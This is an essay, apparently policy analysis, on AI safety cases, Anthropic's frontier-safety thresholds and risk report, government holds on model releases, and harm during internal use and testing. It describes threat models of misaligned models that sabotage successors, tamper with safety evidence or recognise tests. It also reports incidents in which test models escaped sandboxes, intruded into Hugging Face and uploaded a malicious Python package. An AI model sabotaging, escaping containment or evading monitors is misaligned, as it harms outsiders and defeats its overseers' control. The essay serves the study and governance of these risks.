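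Anthropic has since changed two thresholds. In April it had conceded that many models met the literal wording of its threshold for help with novel weapons, and in May it replaced that wording. A model now meets the threshold only if it can replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded weapons team would otherwise need to recruit. There are perhaps only hundreds of such specialists. In July Anthropic clarified that a model does not meet the threshold for automated research if AI merely keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. Both changes may describe the dangers more accurately. But the company rewrote the weapons threshold after its models had arguably met it, and needed only its board's approval to do so, after consulting the Trust.

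Anthropic also stopped listing the specific controls future models would need because such lists proved too rigid. It now describes what a developer should be able to argue. Lord Cullen wanted a similar change for offshore oil and gas, but with a regulator to judge the argument.

The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic complies with laws such as SB 53 through separate documents. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the policy.

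### Anthropic's case about misaligned models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a structured argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a model Anthropic calls Model 2. The main worry is sabotage within the company. For example, a model that helps train its successor could plant a hidden flaw in it or tamper with the evidence researchers use to judge its safety.

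The top claim below is the one that Anthropic's policy recommends developers defend. The report supports it with eight numbered claims, which fall into four groups:

- Top claim: the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
  - Ability: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing (claim 1).
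  - Motive: the misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm (claim 2). Severe misalignment that affects a model in nearly every situation, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely (claim 3). Hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations should do little harm (claim 4).
  - Safeguards: Anthropic is likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from misalignment limited to some situations (claim 5). It is only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if a model is misaligned everywhere (claim 6).
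  - Completeness: Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen (claim 7), and the risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned is low (claim 8).

The argument depends heavily on claim 3, because the safeguards are weakest against a model that is misaligned everywhere. Anthropic gives four reasons to believe the claim. Its experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely. Experience with deliberately adversarial training processes and an examination of how the company trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". An alignment assessment, in which researchers look for signs of bad behaviour, makes it unlikely.

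None of the four reasons is strong enough alone to show that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", so the claim depends on how much evidence they provide together. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each reason is three times as likely to hold for a well-aligned model as for a misaligned one. If the four reasons are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, to 1 to 324, or a chance of about 0.3%. If they all share one flaw and together provide no more evidence than a single reason, the odds fall only to 1 to 12, or a chance of about 8%.

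Anthropic admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, so both earlier models and the new ones could plausibly look better than they are. It also acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that misalignment appearing only in some situations might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

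Anthropic's safeguards rely partly on monitoring what models have already done. Others can stop an action before it happens, including reviews of code changes, programs that block suspicious actions, and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach). The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes but is weak evidence about whether such models are trustworthy.

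The argument ends with an overall assessment, supported by its claims, that the risk is low. The assessment does not rule out a catastrophe, and it includes no figure for how much risk would be too high.

### Whether a regulator could have failed the case

Anthropic did not need any regulator to accept the August report before releasing Mythos 5, which had been available since June. SB 53 does not make a weak argument an offence. In Europe, Anthropic sends the AI Office separate Model Reports, but the Commission would have had to evaluate the model itself before requesting safeguards.

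Under rules like those for British oil platforms, a regulator would have had at least two grounds for withholding acceptance. Its specialists could have asked Anthropic to show that the four reasons for claim 3 do not share a flaw, and refused to accept the case until it did. They could also have asked why the company relies on monitoring after the fact where a model might take an irreversible action. If Anthropic could have blocked more such actions in advance at a reasonable cost, the risk would not be as low as reasonably practicable. Anthropic might have had good answers to both questions, but it did not need to satisfy anyone outside the company.

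A regulator with a numerical limit could have objected more simply that "somewhat likely" might mean 55% or 75%, so the phrase doesn't show whether the risk is below 1 in 100,000.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers, who may publish their disagreements but cannot block a release. A review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the company may have made its decision by then.

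### Models that someone held back

The clearest case of a government reversing a release came in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June. Three days later, it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after an export control directive required it to cut off foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The government cited security concerns, after researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information on carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, an argument from marginal risk.

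Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). National interest is a different criterion from acceptable risk, and a developer could not have tested its model against it in advance. The administration also asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6 that month.

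Anthropic has also restricted or delayed models voluntarily. From April it offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). A limited release is easier to justify than a general one because the company knows who its users are.

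On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described this as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. More detailed accounts say the delay was to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so Anthropic was not holding back a finished model. Amodei wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

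Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

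These examples show that powerful models can be delayed or withdrawn, but none began with a reviewer rejecting a safety case. Companies may also abandon models without announcing it, or add safeguards until a model passes. The British offshore regulator did not formally refuse any existing platform either, but its issue notes recorded the changes it obtained. AI developers publish no comparable record of their reviewers' objections, so outsiders can't tell whether reviews under the frameworks lead to improvements before release or only to approval.

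### What safety engineers object to

Some safety engineers doubt that AI developers' documents count as safety cases. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers borrowed the term but left out much of the method. Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues had recommended safety cases partly because other industries use them. Those industries' experience is a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI only if AI developers follow the same methods.

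One example is a published template with the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The template offers evidence for the claim but no argument connecting the two. A model might fail every test because the tests were too hard, too few or badly run, and only an argument can explain why those possibilities do not matter.

Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because a choice made at one stage can create a danger at another. They disagree with Hilton and colleagues' suggestion that arguments based on a company's culture suit only less capable systems. They think a more capable system may need a safer organisation around it, especially if nobody understands how the system works.

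Their remedy is to begin with hazards, the possible sources of harm, and log them throughout a system's life. The developer first tries to remove each hazard. If that is impossible, the developer reduces the risk and records what remains. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

Suppose Ellerby's model has learned dangerous biology from its training data. Ellerby removes what it can from the data, but the collection is too large for it to find everything. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, then to reason about its safety rules before it answers. The risk owner looks at how often specialists still get useful answers and decides whether that is good enough. The final safety case covers these decisions, the test results, and the plans for monitoring the model after release.

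This method would expose cheap precautions that a company skipped early on, which tests of a finished model might miss. It is less helpful for deciding when to stop adding precautions. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of human extinction could count as an infinite risk, and they suggest avoiding this problem with the British standard of "as low as reasonably practicable". But that standard weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk it removes. If the harm is infinite, it would justify any precaution, however expensive, so someone still has to set a limit. They also acknowledge that AI lacks the established standards from which engineers in other fields derive their safety requirements.

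Clymer and colleagues had answered part of this criticism in 2024, when they wrote that their framework focused on deployment decisions but that developers could adapt it to training decisions. Feakins and colleagues think it is a mistake to separate the two. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, by contrast, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

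Anthropic's August report partly answers their objection, because it covers how the company trained its models and monitors them in use. But it is still a snapshot taken every few months, whereas engineers update a hazard log whenever they find a problem.

### Harm before anyone releases a model

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes models breaking out of their sandboxes and reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public library of Python software. The victims of such incidents are outsiders who never agreed to take part in a test.

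No condition on release applied at that point, and a safety case for the eventual product might not have helped. It would have covered customers' use of the model with filters and identity checks in place, whereas testers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. They may also give it hacking tools and tell it to attack something. A test can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use, and a law that requires more testing before release could increase this danger unless it also covers how companies run their tests.

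Ellerby could write a short safety case for a test of its model's hacking ability. It would need to show that:

- the model cannot reach any computer outside the test network;
- the test machines contain no real passwords or access keys;
- someone would notice an escape and could shut the model down before it did serious harm.

A reviewer might then ask whether the test machines download software updates. If they do, the model may have a route to the internet, and the first claim fails.

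Internal use is a larger gap, because companies can use their newest models for research and software development long before customers get them. In its August report, Anthropic argues that a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about, or that appears only in some situations, is less likely to come from customers' use than from its own. If so, a condition on release addresses the smaller part of this risk.

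Anthropic's policy covers internal models, but the analysis can come after the model is in use. The company has 30 days to publish it after determining that a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. If Ellerby had the same policy, it could start using a model to write code for its successor on 1 March, recognise the greater risk on 1 April and publish its analysis on 1 May, after two months of use.

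Strict release rules could make this worse. If a company needs approval to sell a model but not to use it, a long review gives it a reason to get as much as it can from the model in-house. The public would be safer from misuse by customers, but the company's lead in research might grow.

Anthropic has begun to address this gap. Its 19 October roadmap suggested that policies on dangerous releases may also need to cover the pace of research, and it plans to publish a framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws that include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Nolan reports that Amodei wants risk assessments for internal training runs and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to develop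 the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

A waiting period gives researchers time to examine a model, but 14 days is short, and a fixed wait ends regardless of what they find. The waiting period would protect people better if the company also had to show, before the wait ended, that it could use the model safely.

A law could require a safety case at several points, as British nuclear licensing does. For AI, these might be a dangerous test, the first large-scale internal use and the release. Developers run too many tests for a regulator to review each one. The regulator could instead approve a company's test facilities and the rules for using them, inspect the facilities without warning, and require a new safety case only when a model is much more capable than those the facilities were built to contain.
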